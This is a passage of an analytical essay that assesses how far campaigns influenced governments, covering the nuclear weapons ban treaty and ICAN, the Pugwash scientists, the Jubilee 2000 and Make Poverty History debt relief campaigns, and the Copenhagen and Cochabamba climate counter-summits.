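Campaigners' influence is harder to judge when a government pays them to press for something it already favours. Norway had sponsored ICAN, but the campaign continued without Norway's support. Norway changed government in October 2013, and it later voted against negotiating a ban and stayed away from the talks.

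With the hosts' goodwill, ICAN held civil society forums in Oslo and Vienna as fringe events in the days before the official conferences. Each drew several hundred people, who compared plans and then followed the governments' meeting, where ICAN coordinated the campaigners' participation. Diplomats heard from doctors, researchers and survivors of nuclear explosions, whom earlier talks had often excluded. A post on an ICRC blog (2016) credits ICAN's large presence with building support and legitimacy for the initiative and with encouraging "a principled approach from States". This claim about framing and atmosphere would be difficult to test.

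The five NPT nuclear powers stayed away from Oslo and said in a joint statement that the meeting would distract from their own approach to disarmament. Gibbons reviews histories by Kmentt and the campaigner Ray Acheson, and finds that both writers regard this as a mistake that strengthened the movement. Heather Williams (2026), in *On Theories of Change*, disputes the usual story of a coordinated boycott. The United States and Britain did attend the Vienna conference. Williams interviewed American officials and attended three of the humanitarian conferences, and she objects that supporters of the treaty have written most of its history. Her study comes from a research centre at Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory.

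The Vienna conference ended with Austria alone pledging to pursue measures to "fill the legal gap" for prohibiting and eliminating nuclear weapons. This was a national statement, so it needed no other state's consent. Austria then invited other governments to join what became known as the Humanitarian Pledge, and 127 states endorsed it. Austrian diplomats wrote the pledge, and ICAN's members collected endorsements by lobbying in one capital after another. The endorsements showed how many states might vote for negotiations.

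### From a working group to a treaty

In 2016 a UN working group on disarmament met in Geneva. Any state could take part and none could block a decision. The nuclear-armed states did not attend. In August the group recommended, by 68 votes to 22 with 13 abstentions, that negotiations begin in 2017. The General Assembly agreed in December, with 113 votes in favour, which War on the Rocks attributes to frustration with the slow pace of disarmament. The resolution applied the Assembly's own rules to the negotiations, so a two-thirds majority could adopt a text if consensus failed.

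ICAN's clearest contribution at this stage was getting more governments interested. According to Gibbons, it lobbied states to attend the conferences and working groups and held regional meetings for those that seldom paid attention to nuclear policy. Small foreign ministries often have nobody who works on the subject full time, so a campaign that supplies arguments, briefings and contacts can determine whether their governments send a delegation and vote.

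The Netherlands was the only NATO member to take part in the treaty negotiations. PAX, a Dutch peace group, and its partners had gathered more than 40,000 signatures, which won them a parliamentary debate, and parliament then told a reluctant government to join the talks. This is good evidence that campaigners changed a NATO member's behaviour, though not its policy, since the Netherlands cast the only vote against the treaty.

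Governments kept control of the text. ICAN was disappointed that some of its recommendations failed, including an explicit ban on financing nuclear weapons. The treaty does oblige members to help victims of nuclear use and testing, and its preamble acknowledges the hibakusha, the Japanese survivors of the atomic bombings. A nuclear-armed state that joins the treaty must take its weapons out of operation at once and destroy them within ten years, a deadline that members set in 2022. Members can extend this by up to five years, according to SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that studies armaments.

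### What states would probably have done alone

Austria and Mexico already opposed nuclear weapons before the campaign began. Mexico had led the negotiation of a nuclear-free zone in Latin America in the 1960s, and Austria had written a ban on nuclear weapons into its constitutional law in 1999. In a 2020 article, Müller and Wunderlich call the ban treaty the product of more than fifty years of dispute about disarmament, and they think it makes sense only as a result of the politics of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. On that view, states frustrated over disarmament would have found some way to act even without the campaign.

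Without ICAN, there would probably still have been a conference or two on humanitarian effects, since Norway, Switzerland and the Red Cross were all interested in the subject. Austria might still have made its pledge. A finished treaty by 2017 with 122 votes is less likely, because without such a campaign these states had long won General Assembly majorities that led to no negotiations, although the setbacks after 2010 had also made them more impatient.

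Other groups can claim part of the credit. *Japanese Non-State Actors' Under-Recognised Contributions to the International Anti-Nuclear Weapons Movement* (2022) cites the view of one researcher, Miyazaki, that the treaty would not have entered into force without mayors and hibakusha working alongside the wider network. Japanese survivors and lawyers also supported the 1990s World Court Project, which persuaded the General Assembly to ask the International Court of Justice whether nuclear weapons were legal.

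The campaign's influence on the negotiations was high by Betsill and Corell's indicators. It helped change the framing, the agenda, the positions of many smaller states and probably some of the text. But these indicators measure only influence on a negotiation, and the nuclear-armed states had refused to negotiate.

### Members, money, allies and warheads

The treaty entered into force in January 2021, after its fiftieth ratification. *Japan to Skip Nuclear Ban Treaty Review as Its Non-Nuclear Principles Come* (Asagiri, 2026) reports that the treaty had 75 members and 26 further signatories by December 2026. It has collected fewer signatures in nine years than the land mine treaty did in two days. Even so, its members make up 39 per cent of the UN's 193 states, which exceeds Finnemore and Sikkink's one-third threshold for a norm cascade, but none of the states that matter most to this norm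 has joined.

Campaigners have had some success with investors. The number of banks, pension funds and insurers with substantial investments in companies that make nuclear weapons fell from 338 in 2021 to 260 in 2025, according to PAX. The large Dutch pension fund ABP announced in 2018 that it would sell its investments in such companies. But Norway's state fund had begun excluding them more than a decade before the treaty, and the value of the remaining investments has risen with military spending. No producer appears to have cancelled nuclear work for lack of capital.

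The campaign has prompted debate and a few changed votes in allied countries, but none has joined the treaty. Australia, which had voted against the treaty's annual UN resolution, abstained in 2022. Sweden voted for the treaty in 2017, decided in 2019 not to sign it and joined NATO in 2024. Germany, Norway and the Netherlands were among several allies that observed the first meeting of treaty members in 2022. According to Arms Control Association's *States-Parties Meet on Nuclear Arms Ban Treaty*, the head of the German delegation said that joining would conflict with NATO's nuclear deterrence while Russia was openly aggressive. Germany and Norway did not observe the 2025 meeting.

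Japan stayed away from the treaty's meetings in 2025 and 2026, although it ought to be the most receptive ally. Its organisation of atomic bomb survivors, Nihon Hidankyo, won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2024, and the Arms Control Association reports strong domestic pressure on the government to observe the 2025 meeting. Jiji Press's *Japan Not to Attend N-Arms Ban Treaty Review Conference* (2026) quotes the foreign minister, Toshimitsu Motegi, as saying that attendance "would send the wrong message", and the mayor of Hiroshima, who called the decision contrary to the survivors' wishes. Asagiri writes that the government was meanwhile considering an emergency exception to its long-standing rule against letting nuclear weapons into the country.

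The campaign has had no visible effect on nuclear arsenals. Independent estimates show the world total falling from about 14,900 warheads at the start of 2017 to 12,200 at the start of 2025, but most of the decline came from Russia and the United States dismantling warheads they had already retired. By then the number available to armed forces had begun to rise slowly. China's arsenal more than doubled over the same period, to about 600. All nine nuclear-armed states are modernising their weapons, and New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range forces, expired in 2026.

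### The first review conference

Members of the treaty held their first review conference in New York from 30 November to 4 December 2026. The Associated Press counted 46 observer states in addition to the members and signatories (*UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*, Daily Sitka Sentinel, 2026). There were 31 observers in 2025. None of the nine nuclear-armed states attended.

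The conference adopted a declaration and nine decisions by consensus (Arete News, *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside*, 2026). Its main practical result was a UN-managed programme to match communities harmed by nuclear explosions with governments and charities that offer help. Members postponed a trust fund for victim assistance and environmental clean-up, so the programme depends on voluntary offers. In the declaration, members attacked "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence concepts" and, according to Jiji Press's *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026), expressed alarm at growing reliance on deterrence and the modernisation of arsenals.

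ICAN's executive director, Melissa Parke, told reporters that the conference had already influenced two nuclear powers. Britain had opened an inquiry into the treatment of its nuclear test veterans the week before, and France had just widened its compensation law for test victims. Neither step affects the weapons those countries have now. The timing suggests a link to the conference, but veterans and Polynesian campaigners had pressed both governments for decades. Establishing a link would require testimony or documents showing that British or French officials had the New York meeting in mind.

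*Exciting conclusion to the Nuclear Ban Treaty review* (Parke, 2026) reports about 1,000 non-governmental participants and more than 80 side events at the review. At one of these events, ICAN, Austria and Mexico presented the risks of using AI in nuclear command and control. The final declaration warned of the same risks and called on nuclear-armed states to ensure human control. Two member governments co-hosted the event, so the match in wording is weak evidence of who persuaded whom.

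### Has stigma worked, or only divided the regime?

American governments of both parties have said that reductions will come step by step as international security improves. Critics of the ban share that view and say the ban has changed nothing in the countries that have the weapons. Heather Williams adds that a campaign that depends on public pressure mainly affects democracies, and calls this "tone-deaf" when authoritarian states are cooperating against them. Joe Biden and Emmanuel Macron said in 2022 that the treaty was at odds with the existing disarmament system. Even some sympathetic analysts worry about the ban's effect on the NPT. Gibbons's *Addressing the Nuclear Ban Treaty* describes the ban as a growing crack in the NPT's foundation.

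Supporters reply that nobody expected quick disarmament. Their theory, as Considine summarises it, is that the nuclear-armed states and their allies will not join at first, but a norm against possession will strengthen as more countries join. In this account, allies would shift first because their voters can ask why their security should depend on a weapon that most states have outlawed. If an ally then refused to host nuclear weapons or to help plan their use, the nuclear powers would find their policies harder to sustain. Supporters also say the NPT's nuclear members damaged that treaty by breaking their own promises.

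A change of policy by an ally of a nuclear-armed state would be informative, particularly if the threats it faced had not eased and its ministers gave the treaty or its humanitarian arguments as a reason. Internal papers showing that officials in a nuclear-armed state had dropped a weapon or a deployment because of the stigma would also be informative. The critics' charge that the treaty is divisive would be stronger if states cited the ban as grounds for leaving the NPT or refusing its inspections. More ratifications by countries that never wanted nuclear weapons would not settle the dispute, because both sides expect them.

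On present evidence, the critics are right about the arsenals, but there is less support for their claim that the ban has damaged the NPT. Members had already failed to agree at the 2015 NPT review conference, before the ban existed, because of a dispute over a proposed zone free of nuclear weapons in the Middle East. The 2022 conference broke down over Russia's objections to passages about a Ukrainian nuclear plant. Disputes also blocked the 2026 conference (Arms Control Association, *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, 2026).

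The supporters' theory that stigma works slowly has fared badly with allies since 2022. The period is not a fair test, because Russia's invasion of Ukraine gave those governments a strong reason to keep nuclear protection whatever they thought of the treaty. But supporters have not said by what date an ally should have changed its position, so no amount of delay can count as evidence against the theory.

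### The Pugwash scientists

Scientists had tried from the start to influence the governments that had the weapons directly. Niels Bohr wrote to Franklin Roosevelt about the bomb in 1944, and in June 1945 a committee under James Franck urged the American government to demonstrate the bomb before using it on Japan. The Pugwash conferences, named after the Canadian village where the first one met in 1957, brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War for private discussion. Chatham House lists Pugwash with the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament among the groups that took public concerns to governments, but Pugwash participants relied on access and discretion, and many advised their own leaders.

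Matthew Evangelista, in *Unarmed Forces* (1999), used Soviet archives, memoirs and interviews to trace what became of the scientists' ideas. During the test ban talks, the superpowers disagreed about how to tell an underground explosion from an earthquake. At a Pugwash meeting in September 1962, American and Soviet scientists proposed sealed automatic seismic stations, or "black boxes", that would need few foreign inspectors. Their proposal changed the Soviet negotiating position, and Nikita Khrushchev took it up in a letter to John F. Kennedy that December. The two governments still could not agree on the number of inspections, and the treaty they signed in 1963 did not ban underground tests.

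Their effect on missile defence took longer. From 1964 American participants argued that defences would drive each side to build more missiles to overcome them. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, still rejected this argument when he met Lyndon Johnson in 1967, but in 1972 his government signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which strictly limited such defences. Evangelista shows that Soviet scientists had repeated the argument to officials at home. It is uncertain how much this influenced the Soviet leadership, which also had reason to accept limits because of cost, technical trouble with Moscow's own system and American plans to build one.

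Evangelista attributes the pattern to the structure of the two states. Few outsiders could reach the Soviet leadership, but one who did might change policy quickly, because nobody else could block the change. In Washington, many people could get a hearing, but rivals in Congress or the armed services could undo what they had won. Pugwash therefore depended on a handful of well-placed scientists and on leaders who already wanted an agreement.

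## Debt relief campaigns at the G8 summits

Debt relief is easier to measure than disarmament, because governments announce it in dollars and creditors later record what they wrote off. Two coalitions based in Britain campaigned for it at summits of the Group of Eight (G8), where the leaders of the G7 democracies met with Russia's. Jubilee 2000, which ran from 1996 to 2000, had to persuade several reluctant governments. In 2005, the summit host, Tony Blair's Labour government, welcomed Make Poverty History so warmly that some of the campaign's members feared the government would take it over.

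### One demand with a deadline

Martin Dent, who taught at Keele University, had the idea for Jubilee 2000 in the early 1990s. He proposed to mark the millennium by releasing the poorest countries from their debts, modelled on the jubilee in the Book of Leviticus, when people regain their liberty and property every fiftieth year. The political scientist Joshua Busby traces in *Bono Made Jesse Helms Cry* (2007) how the idea grew into an international coalition. Its national campaigns agreed in Rome in November 1998 to demand a one-off cancellation of the poorest countries' unpayable debts by the end of 2000, through a fair and transparent process. Activists had complained about the same debts for years with little success. The new demand was short enough to fit on a placard, and its deadline would make it obvious if ministers did nothing.

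On 16 May 1998, while G8 leaders met in Birmingham, supporters of Jubilee 2000 formed a seven-mile human chain around the city centre. Most came from churches and church charities, and the Anglican news service ACNS's *Britain* (1998) also lists trade unionists and ten bishops among them. The Independent estimated the crowd at about 50,000, while *The Economic Bondage of Debt and the Birth of a New Movement* (1998), by the campaign's director, Ann Pettifor, puts it at more than 70,000. The chain was the main event of a "People's Summit", several days of meetings that Jubilee 2000 ran with the New Economics Foundation, a think tank. Like other counter-summits, it offered a rival agenda, but its organisers wanted the G8 leaders to act on it. They also handed over about 1.5 million signatures, according to Green Left's *70,000 demand cancellation of Third World debt* (1998).

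The British presidency replied the same day on behalf of the G8 (1998). It called the crowd "a truly impressive testimony" to solidarity with the poor, but promised only to speed up an existing scheme so that every eligible country would enter it by 2000. The campaign had won attention and a place on the agenda, but no new policy. Its petition kept growing, and in 2000 campaigners presented 22 million signatures from 155 countries to the UN Secretary-General, as Third World Network reported at the time. Eurodad's *Another Jubilee moment* gives a final count of 24.1 million.

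### The scheme already under way

The World Bank, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the main creditor governments launched the Heavily Indebted Poor Countries (HIPC) initiative in 1996. A country whose debts exceeded set thresholds first had to follow economic policies that the lenders approved. The lenders then judged at a "decision point" whether the country qualified, and if it did, it began to pay less. After several more years of approved policies, it reached a "completion point", when creditors cut the debt itself. Busby credits the scheme mainly to Kenneth Clarke, Britain's Conservative finance minister, and James Wolfensohn, the World Bank's president, and gives charities a smaller role.

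Finance officials had long worried about moral hazard, the danger that forgiving debts would encourage countries to borrow recklessly again. By 1996 many accepted that the poorest countries would never repay in full, and some economists argued that large debts deterred investment. Jubilee 2000 therefore began with part of the technical case for debt relief already accepted.

Busby doubts that creditors would have enlarged the scheme without a campaign. Only Uganda had reached completion by mid-1998, which might have given them a reason to act, but the scheme had hardly had time to work, Wolfensohn had become less supportive of further relief, and Germany and Japan opposed further relief. Between the Birmingham and Cologne summits, Germany's new chancellor, Gerhard Schröder, softened his country's position and the Pope endorsed the campaign. Bill Clinton and the Canadian prime minister, Jean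 Chrétien, each announced a debt relief plan in March 1999.

Several governments later claimed credit for the Cologne deal. According to a Canadian statement kept by the G7 Research Group, the deal reflected "many elements" of Chrétien's plan, while the German Federal Government's *Cologne Debt Initiative* attributes the expansion to Germany. The campaign may still have influenced the result, since it was lobbying both governments.

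### What creditors promised and what they cancelled

The countries on the scheme's list owed $201 billion in 1997. Jubilee 2000 wanted full cancellation of what they could not pay, without conditions. In June 1999, with 30,000 protesters around the Cologne summit, the G7 Finance Ministers (1999) proposed to cut the debts of countries that might qualify by $27 billion. Older forms of relief alone would have left these debts at $71 billion. Both figures are in net present value, which is what the future payments were worth at the time and is lower than face value for low-interest loans. The ministers also called on governments to forgive aid loans, of which the G7 held about $20 billion at face value.

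The ministers still required governments receiving relief to follow approved economic policies, and added a requirement to plan how they would spend the savings on health, education and other social needs. These governments were to consult civil society on their plans, which was a procedural gain for campaigners in poor countries. The ministers also lowered the threshold for relief from debts worth 200–250 per cent of a country's annual exports to 150 per cent.

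Campaigners and journalists often gave the Cologne promise as $100 billion, a figure that seems to combine old and new relief at face value. Jubilee 2000 calculated that creditors would deliver only $15 billion of it by the end of 2000, so the campaign missed its deadline by a wide margin, the socialist news site WSWS (2000) reported. Tanzania was still spending $168 million a year on debt and $87 million on health after receiving relief, according to Christianity Today's *Jubilee 2000 will disband as planned* (2000). The Jubilee 2000 Coalition had complained that creditors were mostly giving up payments they were not receiving, so the deal would bring people in the indebted countries an average of only $2.83 each per year.

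Much more relief came later. By August 2005, 18 countries had completed the scheme and had $22.1 billion of debt written off in net present value. That year the G8 agreed to cancel what countries that completed it still owed to the World Bank, the IMF and the African Development Bank. The IMF's *Heavily Indebted Poor Countries (HIPC) Initiative and Multilateral Debt Relief Initiative (MDRI)* (2019) estimates the cost to creditors at $76.2 billion for the original scheme and $43.3 billion for the 2005 addition, in 2017 values. By 2019, 36 countries had completed the scheme. Somalia completed it in December 2023, saving $4.5 billion, according to the IMF (2023). Creditors did give up more than $100 billion, as campaigners say, but most of it came years after the deadline and with conditions.

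The relief eased budgets. According to World Bank estimates that Busby cites, debt payments by countries in the scheme fell from 23.5 per cent of government revenue in 1998–1999 to 11.7 per cent in 2005.

### Why some creditors moved before others

Busby explains governments' responses by what relief would cost them, how well the campaign's message fitted their country's values, and whether the officials who could block relief, whom he calls "policy gatekeepers", were willing to allow it. He measures cost by each country's share of the G7's direct loans to the poorest countries, and fit with the campaign's biblical message by the share of people who described themselves as religious.

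| Country | Share of G7 loans | Religious | Promised to cancel all its own loans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 1.6% | 73% | March 2000 |
| United Kingdom | 6.8% | 51.5% | December 1999 |
| Italy | 9.5% | 85% | February 2000 |
| United States | 13.8% | 82.5% | September 1999 |
| Germany | 14.6% | 64% west, 31% east | April 2000 |
| Japan | 24.8% | 26% | April 2000 |
| France | 28.9% | 50% | April 2000 |

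The four countries that stood to lose the least money were the first to promise full cancellation, so cost alone explains much of the pattern. Religion explains little more. Busby counts Britain as a good fit for the campaign's message and France as a poor one, but their religion scores differ by less than two percentage points, on either side of the 50 per cent line. Italy was among the most religious countries but initially resisted debt relief.

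Busby's case study of the United States is more convincing. Clinton promised full cancellation in September 1999, but he needed money from a Republican Congress that disliked foreign aid. Other creditors held back while the American contribution was in doubt. The movement was too small to threaten any member's seat. Its national rally in April 2000 drew 6,000 people, and Larry Summers, then the treasury secretary, later told Busby that refusing relief would not have been "a political disaster".

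Campaigners lobbied key members of Congress one by one, with different arguments. Representatives Jim Leach and John Kasich, who chaired the House banking and budget committees, accepted the financial case. The religious case persuaded Spencer Bachus, a very conservative congressman from Alabama, and Senator Jesse Helms, a famous opponent of foreign aid, who met the Irish singer Bono in September 2000. Sonny Callahan, whose subcommittee controlled the aid budget, held out until churchgoers in members' districts complained and he saw that he would lose a vote. In July 2000, the House voted 216 to 211 to add $155 million for debt relief, with 26 Republicans in favor. Congress approved $435 million in October.

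This is good evidence that the campaign influenced the outcome. The margin was narrow, some of the members who provided it were religious conservatives, and Callahan, an opponent, confirmed that church pressure had moved him. Without the campaign, Congress would probably not have funded Clinton's promise, at least that year.

The biblical appeal for debt relief meant little in Japan, where activists and other governments presented relief as a test of whether the country was a responsible world power. A senior finance official, Takehiko Nakao, told Busby that Japan tends to support whatever the rest of the G7 supports, so campaigners influenced Japan partly by first winning over other governments. Busby remarks that the campaign was strongest in Britain, where it was needed least. Britain's finance minister could approve relief almost alone, and Gordon Brown, who held the post from 1997, already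 favoured it.

Jubilee 2000 rates high on the Betsill and Corell scheme. It changed how people talked about debt, shifted the positions of important states and helped secure a larger, funded programme. But creditors kept their conditions on relief and took many years longer than the campaign had called for.

### A campaign its host embraced

Make Poverty History began in January 2005, before Britain hosted the G8 at Gleneagles in Scotland. It grew to 540 British organisations, including many veterans of Jubilee 2000. Its demands went further than Jubilee 2000's: more aid, cancellation of the debts of 62 countries, an end to protection for Western farmers, and an end to rich countries making poor ones privatise and open their markets. On 2 July some 200,000 people marched in Edinburgh, and the musician Bob Geldof staged free Live 8 concerts in several countries.

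The government wanted much of this already. According to the G7 Research Group, Blair's own Commission for Africa had called in March for doubling aid to the continent. The government also had ties to Oxfam. In *Why Oxfam is Failing Africa*, Katharine Quarmby (2005) reported that Justin Forsyth had left his post as Oxfam's policy director to advise Blair, and that Shriti Vadera, who advised Brown, was an Oxfam trustee. One government source told her that without the campaign Africa would not have been on the summit's agenda. This is doubtful, because the G8's own chronology shows that it had discussed African problems at every summit since the late 1990s.

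In *Africa* (2005), the G8 leaders promised to raise aid to Africa by $25 billion a year by 2010, compared with 2004. They also gave an estimate that aid from all donors to all developing countries would rise by about $50 billion a year, and confirmed the cancellation of debts to the three lenders. On trade, they hoped for an "ambitious and balanced" end to negotiations at the World Trade Organization, but set no date for ending farm subsidies. They accepted that poor countries should "decide, plan and sequence" their own economic policies. This came close to what the campaign wanted, but countries still had to complete the HIPC scheme and meet its economic conditions to get their debts cancelled.

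Governments made the main promises before the Live 8 concerts, so the concerts cannot have caused them. Finance ministers had settled the debt deal by 11 June. The European Union had announced most of the new aid in May, according to Oxfam (2005). The wider campaign had been running for months by then, so it could have affected both decisions. But the Center for Global Development, an American research institute, judged in 2006 that governments had already planned nearly all of the aid increases and had counted some debt relief twice.

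### How far governments kept the Gleneagles promises

Donors kept the debt promise better than the aid promise. The OECD found that they had missed the 2010 aid target by $19 billion and given Africa only $11 billion of the extra $25 billion they had promised. Devex's *Donors missed 2010 aid targets* reports that the recession explained only a little over $1 billion of the total shortfall.

A leaked G8 draft claimed that aid had increased by almost $49 billion, close to the full amount promised, according to KFF's *ONE Report Examines G8 Follow Through On Development Assistance To Africa*. That figure was probably not adjusted for inflation and exchange rates, whereas the OECD measured progress in 2004 dollars.

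Results varied widely between countries. The OECD's *Net Official Development Assistance in 2010* (2011) shows Germany giving 0.38 per cent of national income and Italy 0.15 per cent, although both had promised 0.51. Britain gave 0.56 per cent and had promised to reach 0.7 per cent in 2013. The campaign group ONE found that the United States, Canada and Japan had exceeded their modest targets. Blair could persuade other leaders to announce figures at his summit, but he could not make their parliaments pay.

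Stuart Hodkinson (2005), in *Bono and Geldoff*, objected that the debt promise covered only three of 19 international lenders and would save the first 18 countries little more than $1 billion a year combined. The Inter-American Development Bank joined in 2007 and cancelled another $4.4 billion in debt.

### The complaint about closeness, and the reply

Even before the summit, some members thought Make Poverty History had become too friendly with the British government it was lobbying. Critics told Quarmby that Oxfam had privileged access to ministers, took a line on trade close to Brown's and praised the government when other charities wanted to press it harder. A source in the government thought the coalition's one big mistake was making "no domestic demands of note".

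Hodkinson, writing from the left of the movement, adds that some charities came under pressure to clear sensitive stories with the Treasury, and that Forsyth urged campaigners not to criticise the government. When the summit ended, Geldof gave it ten out of ten on aid and eight on debt. Kumi Naidoo, who chaired the campaign's international umbrella group, complained that "the people have roared but the G8 has whispered", but most of the next day's coverage led with Geldof's verdict. By the end of the year, aid workers were telling The Independent (2005) that celebrities had "hijacked" the campaign.

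The organisers had several answers. Adrian Lovett of Oxfam told Quarmby that a campaign cannot ask politicians for support and then refuse to acknowledge it. A member of the coordinating team, writing in Save the Children's *Make Poverty History and Live 8* (2010), argued that the campaign had always meant to combine lobbying with mass protest and that Live 8 was "part of the plan". The same writer conceded that governments had made little progress on trade. An evaluation that the campaign commissioned found that most people in the aid world came to regard the first reactions to Gleneagles as too harsh, according to Paul Vallely, in *So, Bob, what did you really achieve?*

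Kirsty McNeill sat on the campaign's board and later advised Brown in Downing Street. In Global Dashboard's *Reflections from a poacher, turned gamekeeper, turned poacher* (2012), she calls the risk of co-optation overstated but denies that charities had forced Labour to act. In her view, Labour listened because it already cared about aid and shared many people with the campaign. She says the real damage was complacency, since charities did not ask how much strength they would have under a less friendly government. If she is right, the campaign deserves less credit for British policy than its size suggests.

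The campaign's closeness to Blair probably did not decide the result on trade. He did not control European and American farm policy, and a harsher campaign in London would have had little effect in Paris or Washington. There is even some sign that the campaign influenced trade policy. Britain softened its line on opening African markets, and Peter Carl, the European Commission's senior trade official, complained that "celebrities and NGOs" were behind the change. Carl was unsympathetic to the campaign, so his account is stronger evidence than a campaigner's would be. The criticism that the campaign was too close to Blair is more persuasive on conditions and British policy, where Britain could have acted alone and the coalition asked for little. It also applies to the days after the summit, when Geldof's praise made it easier for leaders to move on.

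### The Jubilee campaign of 2025

Debt problems returned, and campaigners used the Catholic Church's jubilee year of 2025 to revive the movement. They focused mainly on a UN conference on financing for development in Seville in mid-2025, where they wanted a new global agreement on debt cancellation. Debt Justice's *Jubilee 2025*, the British campaign's own account, reports that hundreds of thousands of people took part in actions in more than 40 countries. Governments did not agree to a new framework for dealing with debt, but the final text referred to reform of the debt system and to debt justice laws, which would limit what private lenders can recover through the courts. Debt Justice credits African and other lower-income governments for these references. The campaign had supported them, but its account does not attribute any of the wording to campaigners.

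Later that year campaigners took 68,000 signatures to Downing Street, far fewer than the petition of 2000 had gathered. The creditors they needed to influence were also harder to reach. According to the IMF, by 2019 international lenders and the Paris Club (an informal group of creditor governments) had delivered over 99 per cent of their share of the relief under the HIPC scheme. Other governments had delivered about half of theirs, and commercial lenders had taken little part. Protesters outside a summit have little influence over a bond fund or an oil trader, so the British campaign now wants a law that would bind such lenders in British courts. The government was considering one by the end of 2025.

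## Counter-summits at the UN climate talks

The counter-summits held alongside the UN climate talks have been more ambitious than Jubilee 2000's People's Summit in Birmingham, which lasted a few days and promoted a single demand. Their participants usually want a different economic system as well as a better agreement. Governments have adopted very few of their demands. The official talks take place each year at the Conference of the Parties (COP) to the 1992 UN climate convention, where almost every state has a seat and decisions require consensus.

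### Klimaforum09 and the Copenhagen Accord

Klimaforum09 opened in central Copenhagen on 7 December 2009, the first day of the UN conference, which met a few kilometres away in the Bella Center. More than 50,000 people came, and the programme included 202 debates and 43 films, according to Americans for the Arts' *KlimaForum* (2021). About 360 organisations signed the final declaration. The organisers had drafted it months earlier, and participants discussed it during the event, according to Global Issues' *CLIMATE CHANGE* (2009).

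Klimaforum09's *System change* (2009) called for an end to fossil fuels within 30 years and for industrialised countries to cut emissions by at least 40 per cent from 1990 levels by 2020. It also called on rich countries to pay their "climate debt" (compensation for having used more than their share of the atmosphere) and to support a global fund for the victims of climate change. It rejected carbon trading, nuclear power, carbon capture and the UN's plan to reward countries for preserving forests.

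None of the declaration's main demands appears in the Copenhagen Accord. Barack Obama settled the Accord's terms with the leaders of China, India, Brazil and South Africa on the last day, after a group of 25 leaders had failed to agree. They accepted that warming should stay below 2 °C but set no targets for cutting emissions, and they endorsed both carbon markets and payments for forests. They also promised poorer countries $100 billion a year by 2020 and a new climate fund. Developing countries had long asked for such money, and the leaders did not describe it as compensation. The big environmental groups inside the talks wanted the same 40 per cent cut as Klimaforum09, so the counter-summit could not have claimed sole credit even if leaders had agreed to it.

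On 12 December a march set out from the city centre for the Bella Center. Estimates of its size ranged from 40,000 to 100,000, and police detained nearly a thousand people. Meanwhile, observers were finding it harder to enter the conference. The building held 15,000, and 120 heads of state and government were arriving with their staff. On 16 December Common Dreams (2009) reported that only 1,000 people from civil society would get in on the Thursday and 90 on the Friday. In the end the UN issued 300 passes for the two days, according to *Disenfranchisement of Countries and Civil Society at COP-15 in Copenhagen* by Ian McGregor (2011), an Australian academic who held one of the passes.

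Scholars disagree about whether the protesters caused the restrictions. The sociologist Dana Fisher (2010), in *COP-15 in Copenhagen*, blames rising registration, poor planning and the "merging of movements", meaning the arrival of climate justice activists, some of whom had called online for people to storm the venue. McGregor replies that fire limits and the security of world leaders explain the restrictions. Andy Atkins, director of Friends of the Earth UK, said at the time that he understood there had been unhappiness about protests inside the building, which gives Fisher some support. But he had received no formal explanation, and without one it is impossible to say how much the protests mattered.

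The exclusion was also incomplete, because governments added many campaigners to their own delegations. The number of official delegates rose from 8,041 to 10,591, and McGregor infers that more than 2,500 people from NGOs may have entered as delegates. Delegate status gave them better access than they had lost, but they still could not enter the room where the leaders wrote the Accord.

### Did the demonstrations matter?

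Katharina Rietig followed environmental NGOs through the climate talks from 2009 to 2011 for *Public pressure versus lobbying* (2011). She conducted 28 interviews with government delegates and 11 with campaigners, and observed 85 meetings, press conferences and demonstrations. She judged the NGOs' influence to be low by Betsill and Corell's indicators. They had helped to frame climate change as urgent, but they had not set the agenda, changed the positions of the most powerful states or supplied wording for the Copenhagen Accord. Under a strict reading of the indicators, the framing would raise their rating to moderate.

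Timing mattered, as it had in her study of academics. Most lobbyists reached delegates only after governments had fixed their positions at home.

Rietig rated the demonstrations higher, at moderate to high. Many heads of state decided to attend at short notice, which she attributed partly to public pressure, and government representatives told her that all the attention had made it harder to leave without a deal. This is reasonable evidence that campaigners affected who came and how badly leaders wanted an agreement. It is weaker support for a high rating, because a demonstration can meet her four criteria (a clear message, peaceful conduct, favourable coverage and a large crowd) even if no government responds to it. Negotiators told her that they regarded protests as background noise and a security problem.

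The pressure may even have worked against the campaigners. The leaders it helped to attract discarded the text NGO advisers had been working on, and their need to announce something made a weak agreement more likely. Rietig studied Greenpeace, Avaaz and other members of the Climate Action Network, the main alliance of environmental groups at the talks, so her findings give little reason to think the debates across town at Klimaforum09 influenced the talks.

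In the early hours of 19 December, seven countries, led by Tuvalu, objected to the Accord, and the conference only "took note" of it. McGregor suggests that the seven might not have defied the United States, China and the EU without strong support from campaigners. Campaigners had cheered Tuvalu on, but rising seas alone gave the country enough reason to object.

### Tracing the Cochabamba proposals

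Bolivia also objected. Its president, Evo Morales, invited the world's social movements to a conference in Cochabamba from 20 to 22 April 2010, and his government counted 35,000 participants from 140 countries. The conference was unusual among counter-summits because its host had a seat at the official talks and could submit the conference's conclusions there. UN documents show what happened to those conclusions over the next eight months.

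The *People's Agreement* (2010), adopted at the World People's Conference on Climate Change and the Rights of Mother Earth, warned that the Copenhagen Accord could lead to more than 2 °C of warming. Bolivia formally submitted the agreement's main points to the UN on 26 April, but the chair of the negotiating group left them out of her next draft. She explained in papers from the UN climate convention (UNFCCC) secretariat that she had chosen the material "most conducive to facilitating negotiations" and that states could restore the rest. Bolivia protested and set out the wording it wanted in *To the Ad-hoc Working Group on Long-term Cooperative Action* (2010).

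States revised the draft in Bonn in the first week of August, expanding it from 17 pages to 34. Pablo Solón, Bolivia's ambassador to the UN, announced that the "vast majority" of the Cochabamba proposals were now in it, according to the Council of Canadians' *Cochabamba proposals now in official climate negotiating text* (2010). The UNFCCC's *Negotiating text* (2010), published on 13 August, largely supports his claim. However, nearly all the proposals were in square brackets, which UN drafts use to mark wording that states have not agreed on.

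| Proposal | Draft of August 2010 | Cancún decision, December 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Limit warming to 1 °C | In brackets, beside 1.5 °C and 2 °C | 2 °C, with a later review to consider 1.5 °C |
| Share the remaining carbon budget according to climate debt | In brackets | Absent |
| Create a climate court | In brackets | Absent |
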